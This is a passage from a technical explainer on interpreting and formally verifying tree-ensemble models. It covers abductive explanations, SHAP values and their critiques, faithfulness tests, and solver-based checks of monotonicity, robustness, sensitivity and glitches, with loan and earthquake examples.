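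The formula also has to match the model that the bank uses. Scikit-learn's forests normally average the class probabilities from the trees, but the researchers modified scikit-learn to use majority voting for the forests in the table. The two rules can give different predictions, so a proof about one version doesn't apply to the other. If three trees give an applicant default probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, majority voting predicts repayment, but the average is about 0.57, which predicts default. The 2026 paper has a separate MaxSAT encoding for forests that average probabilities.

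Software errors can also undermine the guarantee. Izza and colleagues left another tool, PyXAI, out of their comparison because a 2025 study had found that some of its explanations were wrong. Some sets of features did not guarantee the prediction, and others contained unnecessary features. One can test for the first kind of error by keeping the listed values fixed, changing the others at random and rerunning the model. If the prediction changes, the explanation is wrong, but random trials can miss such a change.

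### Why the number of trees matters

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir et al., 2025) analyzes how hard it is, in the worst case, to check whether a set of features is sufficient. For a single tree, an algorithm can do this in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. For an ensemble, the problem is coNP-complete. A single counterexample proves that a set is not sufficient, but no algorithm can settle every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

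The problem remains coNP-complete even if every tree has a constant size, because the difficulty comes from combining the trees. Using fewer trees does help, because it limits the number of leaf combinations. Three trees with 100 leaves each have only a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly. For a fixed number of trees, the running time is polynomial, but the exponent grows with the number of trees. The 2025 results indicate that no algorithm can avoid this growth in general.

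Finding the shortest explanation is harder still. Even for a single tree, deciding whether a sufficient set of at most a given size exists is NP-complete. For ensembles, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder than both NP and coNP. This is a good reason to settle for explanations that stop being sufficient if any member is dropped, even if shorter ones exist.

The best tree shape for computing explanations depends on the method. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones, which applies to methods that go through combinations of leaves. These work best with few trees, even if the trees are deep. Solvers can cope with many trees because real ensembles are often much easier than the worst case. In experiments they handled 100 shallow trees in about a second, but their formulas become unworkable for deep trees. A bank that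 needs a hundred trees for accuracy should therefore limit their depth and use a solver, while one that can manage with two or three can let them grow deeper and check every combination of leaves.

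## Do SHAP values repair the defects?

Gain and path contributions give most of the credit for a joint effect to the feature that the tree happens to test later. SHAP values address this by averaging each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. The averaging rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

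Suppose a doctor learns a patient's symptoms one at a time and estimates the model's output after each one. The estimate starts at the model's average output and ends at its actual output for this patient. Each symptom gets credit for the change in the estimate when the doctor learns of it. A path contribution is the credit in one order, the order of the tests in the tree, while a SHAP value is the average credit over all orders. If v(S) is the expected output when the doctor knows only the features in the set S, the SHAP value of feature i among M features is

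φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S without i</sub> [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

For a patient with both symptoms, the two Fever and Cough models give these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 20 | 25 |
| Expected output, given a fever | 40 | 45 |
| Expected output, given a cough | 40 | 50 |
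| Output with both | 80 | 90 |
| SHAP value of Fever | 30 | 30 |
| SHAP value of Cough | 30 | 35 |

In Model B, learning about the cough raises the estimate from 25 to 50 if it comes first and from 45 to 90 if it comes second, so Cough's SHAP value is the average of 25 and 45, which is 35. Fever adds 20 or 40, so its value is 30. Cough's value therefore rises from Model A to Model B, as it should, and Fever's stays the same. The average size of the SHAP values over all four kinds of patient follows the same pattern, with Cough rising from 20 to 25 and Fever staying at 20, whereas gain moved both features in the wrong direction.

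Lundberg and colleagues show that, for a given method of calculating v, SHAP values are the only division of the output that meets three conditions. The values add up to the output minus the average, missing features get nothing, and the values are consistent, unlike gain and path contributions. They also asked 34 people to divide Model A's 60-point rise between the two symptoms, and the most common answer was an equal split. That suggests people find the rule fair, but they could find it fair even if it didn't help them predict what the model will do.

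SHAP values also supply some of what a single importance score leaves out. They have signs, which would reverse if the codes for "repaid" and "default" were swapped. An extension called SHAP interaction values separates joint effects from individual ones. For the patient with both symptoms, it divides Model A's 60 points into 20 for Fever alone, 20 for Cough alone and 20 for the combination. In an additive model, the combination would get zero.

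### How TreeSHAP works

A model with 100 features has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible sets S, far too many to try. Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP algorithm avoids trying them all because a leaf's output depends only on the features tested on the path to it.

The algorithm goes down each tree once, tracking all the sets together. At a test on income, it follows the applicant's branch for the sets that include income, and both branches for the others, weighted by the share of training examples that went each way. It keeps a separate record for each set size of how much weight reaches each node, because the formula weights sets by size. At a leaf, it uses these records to calculate how much the leaf's value adds to the SHAP value of each feature on the path. The SHAP values of a sum of trees are the sums of the trees' SHAP values, so the algorithm can treat each tree separately.

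Tree SHAP's running time grows in proportion to TLD² for T trees with up to L leaves and a depth of D, compared with TL2<sup>M</sup> for trying every subset of the M features. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

SHAP values must add up to the output minus the average output, so a user can check the total. For boosted classifiers, the output is normally the raw score, before the logistic function turns it into a probability. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports that a faster variant, Linear TreeSHAP, fails this check on large trees because of numerical errors. In one test with ten features, the total was off by less than a trillionth with 10 leaves and by about 10 with 10,000 leaves. A correct total doesn't prove that the individual values are right, because path contributions add up to the same total.

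### What to assume about the unknown features

Calculating v(S) requires a way to handle the features outside S. The conditional version averages the model's output over cases that match the applicant on the features in S. The interventional version fills in the remaining features from other people's records, whether or not those values fit the applicant's.

Suppose half the bank's applicants have low salaries and low deposits, and the other half have high salaries and high deposits. The model predicts default for low salaries and never tests deposits. For an applicant with a low salary, the conditional version gives salary and deposits 0.25 each, because learning either one reveals the other. The interventional version gives salary 0.5 and deposits 0. It computes these values by running the model on applicants with low salaries and high deposits, who don't exist in the data. Permutation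 importance has the same problem with correlated features.

*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as roughly between being true to the data and being true to the model. The interventional version is the right one for the dependence claim. If changing a feature never changes the output, whatever the other features are, its interventional SHAP value is exactly zero. An interventional value that is clearly not zero therefore proves that the model's output depends on the feature. The deposits example shows that a conditional value doesn't prove this.

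TreeSHAP has an interventional setting, which needs a background sample of cases, and a path-dependent setting, which uses the counts of training cases stored in the trees. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two give different values when features are correlated. The path-dependent setting only approximates the conditional version, although software guides often treat them as the same, and the order of the tests in a tree can still affect its values.

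In the earlier variant of Model A, 80% of patients with a fever also have a cough, and the average output is 32. This example assumes that half of all patients have each symptom, so 80% of those with a cough also have a fever. For a patient with both symptoms, the true conditional version and the interventional version both give each symptom 24. If the tree tests fever first, the path-dependent setting gives Fever 36 and Cough 12, an even less equal split than the 32 and 16 from path contributions. When only the cough is known, the path-dependent setting weights the two fever branches equally because half of all patients have a fever, and ignores that 80% of patients with a cough have one. If the tree tests cough first, the two values swap, although the predictions are identical.

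In a large ensemble, the effects of feature order may cancel out across trees that test features in different orders. Padi and colleagues compared the two settings on XGBoost models that predict whether students will answer a question correctly. Several of the 13 features were strongly correlated, but the two settings ranked them in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.989. Individual values can still differ between the settings, and the paper does not claim that they match.

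### When an irrelevant feature gets the largest value

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and others argue in a series of papers that SHAP values are misleading even when the software calculates them exactly. They judge the values against a logical definition of relevance, in which a feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature also belongs to no contrastive explanation, so no minimal change that reverses the prediction includes it.

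*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four yes-or-no features. It can be written as a machine's alarm that sounds if the machine is not in maintenance mode and exactly one of three sensors has tripped. Suppose the machine is not in maintenance mode and no sensor has tripped, so the alarm is silent. The only abductive explanation is the three sensors, because with none of them tripped the alarm stays silent in either mode. The mode is therefore irrelevant to this prediction.

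The mode nevertheless has the largest SHAP value. If all 16 combinations are equally likely, learning that the machine is not in maintenance mode changes the expected output as follows:

| Sensors already known not to have tripped | Before learning the mode | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

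The mode is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its SHAP value is the average of the four changes, about 0.172. Each sensor gets about −0.120. The mode scores highest because it makes a difference while some sensors are still unknown, even though it makes none once all three are known.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a regression tree in which a feature that determines the output has a SHAP value of zero. The tree has two features and outputs 1 whenever the first is 1. Otherwise it outputs −0.5 if the second is 0 and 1.5 if the second is 1. When both are 1, learning the first feature's value before the second's raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and learning it after the second's lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. SHAP averages these two changes, so they cancel out. The second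 feature gets 0.25, although changing it alone would not change the output. A SHAP value of zero therefore does not prove that the model ignores a feature.

Marques-Silva and Huang counted such cases among all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 1.9% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had the largest SHAP value for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. This happened in only 1,664 of the 1,048,544 combinations of function and input, or 0.16%. A milder problem, in which an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one, affected about 10% of the combinations. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that misleading cases exist for any number of features above two or three. Neither result establishes how often the problem arises in practice, because trained classifiers are not a random selection of functions.

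Létoffé and colleagues define "misleading" as disagreeing with logical relevance, but SHAP values measure changes in the expected output, and learning the alarm's mode does change it. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) takes a similar view, treating the usual SHAP score as one of several that can be built from Shapley's rule. These arguments defend the calculation, but not the way people often read it. An engineer who sees the mode at the top of the chart may wrongly assume that switching it could set off the alarm.

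Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's rule but setting v(S) to 1 if S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the alarm example, each sensor then gets one third and the mode gets zero. No fast exact algorithm is known for these scores, so their tool, nuSHAP, estimates them. For complex models, nuSHAP also checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so it no longer proves that the guarantee holds for the rest.

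They compared nuSHAP's rankings with those of the SHAP software, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. The average overlap was between 0.05 and 0.43 for boosted trees on three datasets, and between 0.69 and 0.84 for single trees on two. They conclude that the two tools' results are essentially uncorrelated, but the figures for single trees don't support that. Their comparison used general-purpose SHAP explainers instead of TreeSHAP.

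### The same SHAP value, different responses

A refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP values can't reliably answer this kind of question. Two trees with a single feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, are enough to show why:

- **Tree 1** outputs 1 if x is between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0 otherwise.
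- **Tree 2** outputs 1 if x is between 0.45 and 0.55 or between 0.9 and 1, and 0 otherwise.

Both trees have an average output of 0.2. At x = 0.5, both output 1, so x has a SHAP value of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in each. If x rises to 0.58, Tree 1 still outputs 1, but Tree 2 outputs 0. Nobody could tell from the SHAP value which tree's output would change.

The reverse also happens. A third tree might output 1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and again between 0.8 and 1. Near 0.5 it behaves exactly like Tree 1, but its average output is 0.4, so its SHAP value there is 0.6. With a single feature, conditional and interventional SHAP values are the same, so switching between them wouldn't help.

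The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the values add up to the output minus the average. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's value depends only on its own function. Suppose an analyst uses the values to decide which of two ways a model behaves near x. Let the sensitivity be the lowest chance of a correct answer among models that behave one way, and the specificity the lowest chance among models that behave the other way. Then

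specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

and an analyst who tosses a coin already achieves a total of 1.

The proof works by fixing the model's behaviour near x and adjusting it further away, which changes the average and therefore the SHAP value. This adjustment can make the SHAP values equal for any two kinds of behaviour near x, so an analyst relying on SHAP values must give the same answer for both models.

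### How far the theorem applies to trees

Bilodeau and colleagues wrote their theorem with neural networks in mind, and it doesn't strictly cover tree ensembles. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously around x and that some of the background data lie outside that neighbourhood. Income and age usually fit, apart from rounding, but a yes-or-no feature doesn't, because it has no nearby values. The theorem also assumes that the possible models include functions that join the behaviour near x to sloping lines further away, but trees produce only steps.

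However, the argument also works with steps, because the proof needs the sloping lines only to adjust the average, and Tree 2 does that with an extra step between 0.9 and 1. A boosted model can add such a step with one small tree. Limits on depth, the number of trees and the possible thresholds restrict which functions an ensemble can represent, but an ordinary ensemble can still represent plenty of them. The theorem covers only the interventional version of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but haven't proved one.

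The theorem is about the worst case, and real training procedures don't choose models in order to fool an analyst. But Bilodeau and colleagues also give evidence beyond the worst case. They prove that for one simple family of random curves, the sign of the SHAP value disagrees with the direction of the slope more than a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks, though not tree ensembles, on five tabular and three image datasets, and used SHAP values to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. The results were close to guessing in almost all cases, though both tasks were generally easier on the tabular data.

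Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. For a neural network, this may take many runs. In one of their examples, it takes about 20,000 to find out whether the output is sensitive to any of ten features. For one feature of a tree ensemble, such as income, a short list of runs is enough. If the other features stay fixed, the output can change only where income crosses a threshold in the trees. With 200 different income thresholds, 201 runs, one in each interval, determine how the prediction for this applicant responds to any change in income. For the 23-year-old whom the bank refused at 62,000, one of those runs would show the approval at 60,000.

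### How faithful SHAP values are to tree models

An explanation is faithful if the features it ranks highest really do matter most to the model. To measure this, one can change those features and see how much the output moves. Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, do this exactly for tree ensembles that predict a number. They add random noise to the features in a set S, which turns the input x into x′, and define the squared prediction gap as

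PG²(x, S) = expected value of [f(x′) − f(x)]².

Other researchers usually estimate such averages from random samples, but the structure of the trees makes sampling unnecessary here. Each leaf corresponds to a box, and the noise is independent across features, so the probability that x′ falls in the overlap of two boxes is a product of one probability per feature. Adding up the results for all pairs of leaves gives the exact gap, in time that grows with the square of the total number of nodes.

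Gajewski and colleagues then built their own ranking by repeatedly adding the feature that increases the gap most, and compared it with path-dependent TreeSHAP on three datasets. For single trees, the two methods chose the same top feature for 33% to 76% of inputs. For boosted models of up to 40 trees, the range was 13% to 57%. Agreement was lowest when the noise was small, at 13% to 19% of inputs for noise of a tenth of a standard deviation. The datasets had between 8 and 17 features, so choosing at random would have produced agreement for 6% to 13% of inputs. So SHAP's top feature for boosted trees is often not the one to which the prediction is most sensitive nearby, which is the weakness the theorem predicts.

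SHAP did better on remove-and-retrain, a test in which researchers delete the top-ranked features, train new models without them and measure how much the predictions worsen. It identified the most important features more accurately than the gap-based ranking did. This test measures how much information is lost when a feature is no longer available, whereas the gap measures how one model responds to small changes. A ranking can therefore do well on remove-and-retrain and still mislead an applicant about the effect of a pay rise.

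Padi and colleagues also used remove-and-retrain, on two datasets of about 2.6 million and 241,000 answers. Removing the features that TreeSHAP ranked highest reduced performance more than removing random ones, but removing the top features by gain or permutation importance reduced it about as much as TreeSHAP's did. The inconsistency of gain may therefore matter little when choosing which features to keep. The test can't confirm that SHAP describes a particular model correctly, because each removal requires training a new model.

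Another approach is to build data in which the right answer is known. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, generated 24 datasets with two features. In half of them, the underlying rule needed both features equally. They report that SHAP methods always favoured one feature over the other. Some of this preference may come from the models rather than from SHAP. The forests used trees only two levels deep, and one forest reached just 85% accuracy on noise-free data, so it had not fully learned the rule.

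### Faults that SHAP can bring to light

Defenders also argue that SHAP has proved effective and has been cited more than 34,000 times. Létoffé and colleagues quote this defence and reply that popularity can't establish rigour. Citations are weak evidence, but SHAP plots have helped to expose real problems, including in studies of earthquakes and cardiovascular disease.

The 23-year-old's refusal shows how this can happen. Suppose the bank approves 80% of applicants, including nearly everyone who earns 62,000, and normally approves 23-year-olds at the same rate as everyone else. For the refused applicant, income has an interventional SHAP value of −0.3 and age −0.5. For a 23-year-old on 60,000, the values are +0.2 for income and 0 for age. On a plot of SHAP values against income, the refused applicant would appear as a dot far below the others, and an analyst might investigate. But a plot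 of 1,000 sampled applicants may not include such a case. Like permutation importance, the average size of the SHAP values would hardly reflect such a rare case. SHAP values can also change when the bank retrains the model.

A fault can also show up in SHAP values without looking like one. In an early version of their model, Padi and colleagues measured each skill's difficulty by the share of correct answers in all the other training records for that skill. This accidentally revealed whether each answer was correct, which the model was supposed to predict. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, the share among the other 99 is 59/99 for a correct answer and 60/99 for a wrong one, so a single threshold separates them perfectly.

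The trick worked only on the training data. On new students, the model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, fell from about 0.77 to 0.63. Skill difficulty accounted for 36% of the total SHAP importance. This described the model accurately, but a teacher might have found it reasonable, since harder skills do lead to more mistakes. Padi and colleagues found the error because the model failed the remove-and-retrain test, which it passed after they corrected the calculation.

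## How can a rule be checked for every possible input?

A SHAP plot would show the bank's odd refusal only if the plotted applicants happened to include a 23-year-old who earns about 62,000. Formal verification uses a solver to search for such an applicant.

### From a rule to a search

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the specification as a formula.
2. Negate it. "Every input obeys the rule" is false exactly when some input breaks it, so the negated formula describes a counterexample.
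3. Encode the model by turning each tree into nested if-then-else terms and adding them up.
4. Ask the solver for an input that satisfies the negated formula. If the solver proves that there is none, the rule holds throughout the domain.

Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Lateral spreading happens when an earthquake makes the ground slide sideways towards an open edge, such as a riverbank. The model predicts spreading at a site if its score is above 0. Its features are the depth of the groundwater in metres (g), the strength of the shaking as a fraction of gravity (p) and the distance to the nearest open edge in kilometres (ℓ). It has two trees:

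h<sub>1</sub> = if g < 2.5 then (if p < 0.42 then 0.3 else 0.5) else (if p < 0.42 then −0.1 else 0.05)

h<sub>2</sub> = if ℓ < 1 then 0.2 else −0.3

Engineers don't expect spreading where the groundwater is deep, so the specification is:

for every site in the domain: if g > 5, then h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub> ≤ 0.

The negation asks for a site with g > 5 and h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub> > 0. A depth above 5 is also above 2.5, so the first tree can output only −0.1 or 0.05. That leaves four possible totals:

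| | Less than 1 km from an edge | 1 km or more |
|---|---|---|
| Shaking below 0.42 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| Shaking of 0.42 or more | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The solver can return the site g = 5.5, ℓ = 0.5 and p = 0.45. This site's total is 0.25, which is above the threshold of 0, so the model breaks the rule. The model predicts spreading at every site with groundwater this deep that lies within 1 km of an edge. If the second tree's first leaf held −0.06 instead of 0.2, the highest total would be −0.01, and the solver would prove that the model follows the rule.

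Kumar's full model has 100 trees and 2,380 leaves, so there are far too many combinations of leaves to list. Kumar used Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which adds arithmetic to the yes-or-no logic of a SAT solver. If Z3 finds that two leaves can't occur together, it discards every combination that contains both. For formulas like these, it always reaches an answer given enough time and memory.

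### Rules that a solver can check

Let f(x) be the bank's score for applicant x. The bank approves the applicant when the score is above 0. The table lists five kinds of rule, each of which must hold for all applicants x and x′ in the domain.

| Kind of rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | x<sub>debt</sub> > 400,000 ⇒ f(x) ≤ 0 | The bank never lends to anyone with a debt above 400,000 |
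| Combined condition | x<sub>income</sub> < 10,000 and x<sub>debt</sub> > 50,000 ⇒ f(x) ≤ 0 | It never lends to anyone with both a low income and a large debt |
| Monotonicity | x<sub>income</sub> ≤ x′<sub>income</sub>, all else equal ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′) | A higher income never lowers the score |
| Robustness | \|x′<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>\| ≤ ε for every feature i ⇒ same decision for x and x′ | Small changes never reverse the decision |
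| Insensitivity | x and x′ differ at most in race ⇒ same decision for x and x′ | Changing only the applicant's race never changes the decision |

A robustness rule usually has to be about particular applicants. If the bank approves or refuses people based on income, some people with almost the same income will fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. Analysts therefore fix x to a real applicant and check only the inputs close to it.

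The bank's income rule is slightly weaker than monotonicity of the score. It is broken only when a rise in income turns an approval into a refusal, so a score can fall from 0.9 to 0.8 without breaking it. The rule's negation is that there are two applicants aged 18 to 90 who differ only in income, where the one who earns less has f(x) > 0 and the one who earns more, up to 500,000, has f(x′) ≤ 0. For the bank's model, the solver could return the 23-year-old with incomes of 60,000 and 62,000.

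If the trees test the ratio of debt to income, the analyst needs to define "all else equal" carefully, because a pay rise also changes the ratio. They can encode the test "ratio below 0.4" as "debt below 0.4 × income", which an SMT solver can handle.

### Proving monotonicity one tree at a time

Checking a rule that compares two applicants requires two copies of the model, one for each applicant. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, checked monotonicity this way. They made all features but one equal across the two copies and had the solver search for a pair in which the input with the higher value of that feature got the lower output. Doubling the formula makes the search much slower. On a model of 100 trees, Kumar's solver took 480 seconds to prove monotonicity.

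Checking each tree separately took 0.6 seconds in total. This works because the score is a sum. If x′ has a higher income than x and is otherwise the same, then

f(x′) − f(x) = Σ<sub>t</sub> [h<sub>t</sub>(x′) − h<sub>t</sub>(x)].

If no tree's output falls as income rises, every term is zero or more, and so is the total. This proves the rule for the whole ensemble, although the solver checks only one tree at a time.

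An ensemble can be monotone even if one of its trees fails the test. Suppose one tree adds 0.3 to the score for incomes above 50,000 and another subtracts 0.1 for the same incomes. The second tree fails, but together they raise the score by 0.2. If the second tree's threshold were 55,000 instead, the score would rise by 0.3 at 50,000 and fall by 0.1 at 55,000, so the ensemble would not be monotone. Even then, the fall would reverse a decision only if the other trees' outputs added up to between −0.3 and −0.2.

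In boosted models, later trees correct earlier ones, so an ordinary model will often contain trees that fail the check. The analyst can group a failing tree with others that might offset it and check the group's total, since the proof works however the sum is divided. If the group also fails, the slower search with two copies of the whole model can settle the question.

The tree-by-tree test is most useful for models trained with a monotone constraint, an XGBoost option that rejects splits that would reverse the chosen direction. This constraint can't enforce a threshold rule. The score for spreading might fall steadily as the groundwater gets deeper and still be above 0 at 5 metres because other features raise it.

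### How the search methods differ

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) turns the search into an optimisation problem. Like the SAT encoding, it has variables for the thresholds and leaves, but it links them with linear constraints. The solver looks for the highest possible score, or for any score above 0. If it runs out of time while maximising, it can still report the highest score it has found.

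Other methods calculate an upper limit on the score. The simplest adds up the highest leaf value that each tree could reach. If that total is at most 0, the score can never be above 0, and the rule holds. But the highest leaves may require contradictory inputs. Suppose one tree outputs 0.4 for incomes below 30,000 and −0.5 for higher incomes, and another does the reverse. The limit is 0.8, although the true total is always −0.1.

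This is an example of abstraction, which replaces the exact set of possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to calculate. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, explain that a property proved for the larger set also holds for the real program, but that the method can raise false alarms. Dividing the domain into parts can remove these false alarms. In the example, treating incomes below 30,000 separately from higher incomes gives a limit of −0.1 in each part, which proves the rule.

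Clique search accounts for which leaves can occur together. It builds a graph with a point for each leaf and joins leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another. If every two boxes in a set overlap, some input lies in all of them, so a clique with one leaf from every tree is a combination that some input can reach. Finding the clique with the highest total would give the exact maximum, but this can take too long for a large ensemble. Faster versions merge the trees a few at a time and give only an upper limit on the maximum.

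Devos and colleagues compared their SMT method with a fast clique method on a model of 50 trees that recognises handwritten digits. For each of 250 images, they tested whether changing every pixel by less than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255 could make the model output each of the nine wrong digits. When no such change existed, the SMT method always proved it. The clique method failed to do so in 5.7% of cases.

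The method first removes the branches that the question makes unreachable. For instance, a question about men aged 32 or older can never lead to the branch for people under 23. On the digit questions, this step removed about 80% of the leaves. If the solver still runs out of time, the method divides the domain in two and tries each half.

### What the checks cost

*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to determine whether changing one feature can ever change an ensemble's decision, even if no tree is more than three tests deep. For a single tree, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

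The proof shows that an ensemble can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle has m conditions, each satisfied if at least one of three yes-or-no statements holds. Each condition becomes a tree that outputs 1/m if the condition is met and −1 if it isn't. The total is 1 when all the conditions are met and at most −1/m otherwise, so the ensemble outputs "yes" only when the input is a solution. One of the conditions is that an extra switch is on. Turning off the switch can change the decision only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for checking sensitivity would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which is possible only if P = NP.

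Trained models are often easier to check than such puzzles. Ahmad and colleagues' tool, SensPB, uses pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are sums of yes-or-no variables multiplied by whole numbers. It scales up the leaf values and rounds them to whole numbers. The rounding always makes a violation easier to find, so the model has no violations if the tool finds none.

For artificial models of 200 trees with a depth of 6, SensPB took an average of 16 seconds per feature, while a standard SMT encoding exceeded the one-hour limit. Both used the Z3 solver, so the difference came from the encoding.

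*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared MILP with SMT on a search for abrupt reversals in a model's output. On 10 of 15 models, the SMT solver didn't finish for any feature within 5,000 seconds. The MILP solver finished for most features of every model. On one diabetes model that both could handle, MILP averaged 0.8 seconds and SMT averaged 1,149.

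Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, used mixed-integer linear programming to check robustness around test cases from six datasets. Checking time grew roughly exponentially with both the depth and the number of trees. Boosted models were about ten times faster to check than random forests. The researchers tuned each kind of model separately, so differences in size may explain part of that gap.

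| Study | Check | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Threshold or combined condition | 100 trees, depth 5, 4 features | Under 1 second |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Sensitivity to one feature | 50 trees, depth 6, 784 features | 15 seconds on average |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Sensitivity to one feature | 100 trees, depth 8, 28 features | 20 minutes on average, over an hour for at least one feature |
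| Chandra and colleagues | Abrupt reversals | Up to 1,000 trees, depth 8, hundreds of features | Within about 1.5 hours in most cases |
| Gerlach and colleagues | Robustness around test cases | Tuned separately for each dataset | 0.1 to 1,000 seconds |

The times in the table suggest that a bank would have time to check a boosted model of ordinary size after each retraining, if it keeps the trees shallow. The times can't be used to rank the tools, because the checks and computers differed.

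### Sensitivity to a protected feature

Changing a single feature can flip a close decision or completely reverse a confident one. Ahmad and colleagues illustrate this with a two-tree model that recommends television programmes. Changing one feature moves the score from −1.1 to 0.7, which raises the probability of a recommendation from 25% to 67%. Changing another moves the score from 10.1 to −9.9, from near certainty that the viewer will like the programme to near certainty that they won't.

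They therefore add a margin p to the definition. A model is sensitive to a set of features S if two inputs differ only in S, but one has a probability of at least 0.5 + p and the other has a probability of at most 0.5 − p. Their experiments used p = 0.15, so the solver looked for changes from at least 65% to at most 35%. Even if it finds none, the model may still approve one applicant at 51% and refuse another at 49% because of race. Proving the insensitivity rule in the earlier table requires a check with no margin.

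Devos and colleagues varied the margin on a model of 30 trees that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They looked for two people who differed only in sex but received very different predictions. The model had to give one person a probability of at least q of earning less than that amount, and the other a probability of at most 1 − q. For q up to 0.8, the solver found such pairs fairly easily. Above 0.85, it proved that there were none. Between those values, it couldn't determine within 20 minutes whether any existed.

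An analyst could not tell from the model's accuracy of 86.7% that changing only a person's sex could move a prediction from 80% to 20%. The results also show that rules that are barely true or barely false may be the hardest for a solver to check. If a check runs out of time, an analyst can try a looser or stricter margin and may still learn something useful.

### Glitches

Monotonicity is the wrong rule for some features. The youngest and oldest borrowers might default most often, so the bank may want the score to rise with age and then fall. But it would still be suspicious if the model approved applicants aged 40 and 42 and refused an otherwise identical applicant aged 41.

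Chandra and colleagues call such a reversal a glitch. It consists of three inputs, x<sup>−</sup>, x and x<sup>+</sup>, that differ only in one feature and have increasing values of it. The output at x is either lower than both of the others or higher than both. The glitch has a magnitude of at least α if

min(|f(x) − f(x<sup>−</sup>)|, |f(x) − f(x<sup>+</sup>)|) / |x<sup>+</sup> − x<sup>−</sup>| ≥ α.

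Large jumps over a short distance therefore have the greatest magnitude. The 23-year-old's refusal is a glitch if the model approves the same applicant at 60,000 and 64,000 but refuses them at 62,000. A model whose score is monotone in a feature can't have a glitch in that feature.

Chandra and colleagues found a glitch in how a breast cancer model used a measure of the number of indentations in a cell's outline. More indentations usually suggest cancer, but within a tiny range of the measure, the predicted likelihood of cancer dropped sharply and then rose again. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

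The researchers found glitches in almost every model they examined. However, many of their searches required a magnitude of only 0.001, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. At that setting, a gradual rise and fall in the model's output over a feature's whole range can count as a glitch if it changes the decision and then changes it back. A sensible loan model's output could rise and fall with age in this way.

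Their searches close to test cases, which found glitches in seven of ten models, are better evidence of abrupt reversals. In one model, small changes could reverse the decision around 258 of 2,200 test cases, and the search found 34 glitches. For 35 of the 258 cases, the nearby training data also contained both classes, so a change of decision was to be expected. Searching for glitches gave the researchers a shorter list to investigate than searching for every case where a small change could reverse the decision.

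Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches come from regions with little training data, but they haven't tested this. They also write that no known tool checks monotonicity automatically, although Devos and colleagues had done so with their own tool in 2020.

### Counting the affected regions

One counterexample proves that a rule is false, but not that the problem is common. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the regions of the input space where changing a chosen feature can change the output by more than a set amount.

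Their small example has two features with two thresholds each, which divide the input space into 3 × 3 = 9 regions. They let the chosen feature cross one threshold and look for a change in output of more than 80. Only one pair of regions qualifies, with outputs of −15 and 70, so they count 2 of the 9 regions.

For larger models, their tool XCount estimates the number by sampling. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the estimate Ĉ satisfies

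Pr[(1 − ε)C ≤ Ĉ ≤ (1 + ε)C] ≥ 1 − δ,

where C is the true count. With both set to 0.1, the estimate is within 10% of the true count at least 90% of the time. In tests where the researchers could calculate the exact count, 99% of the estimates were within 10%.

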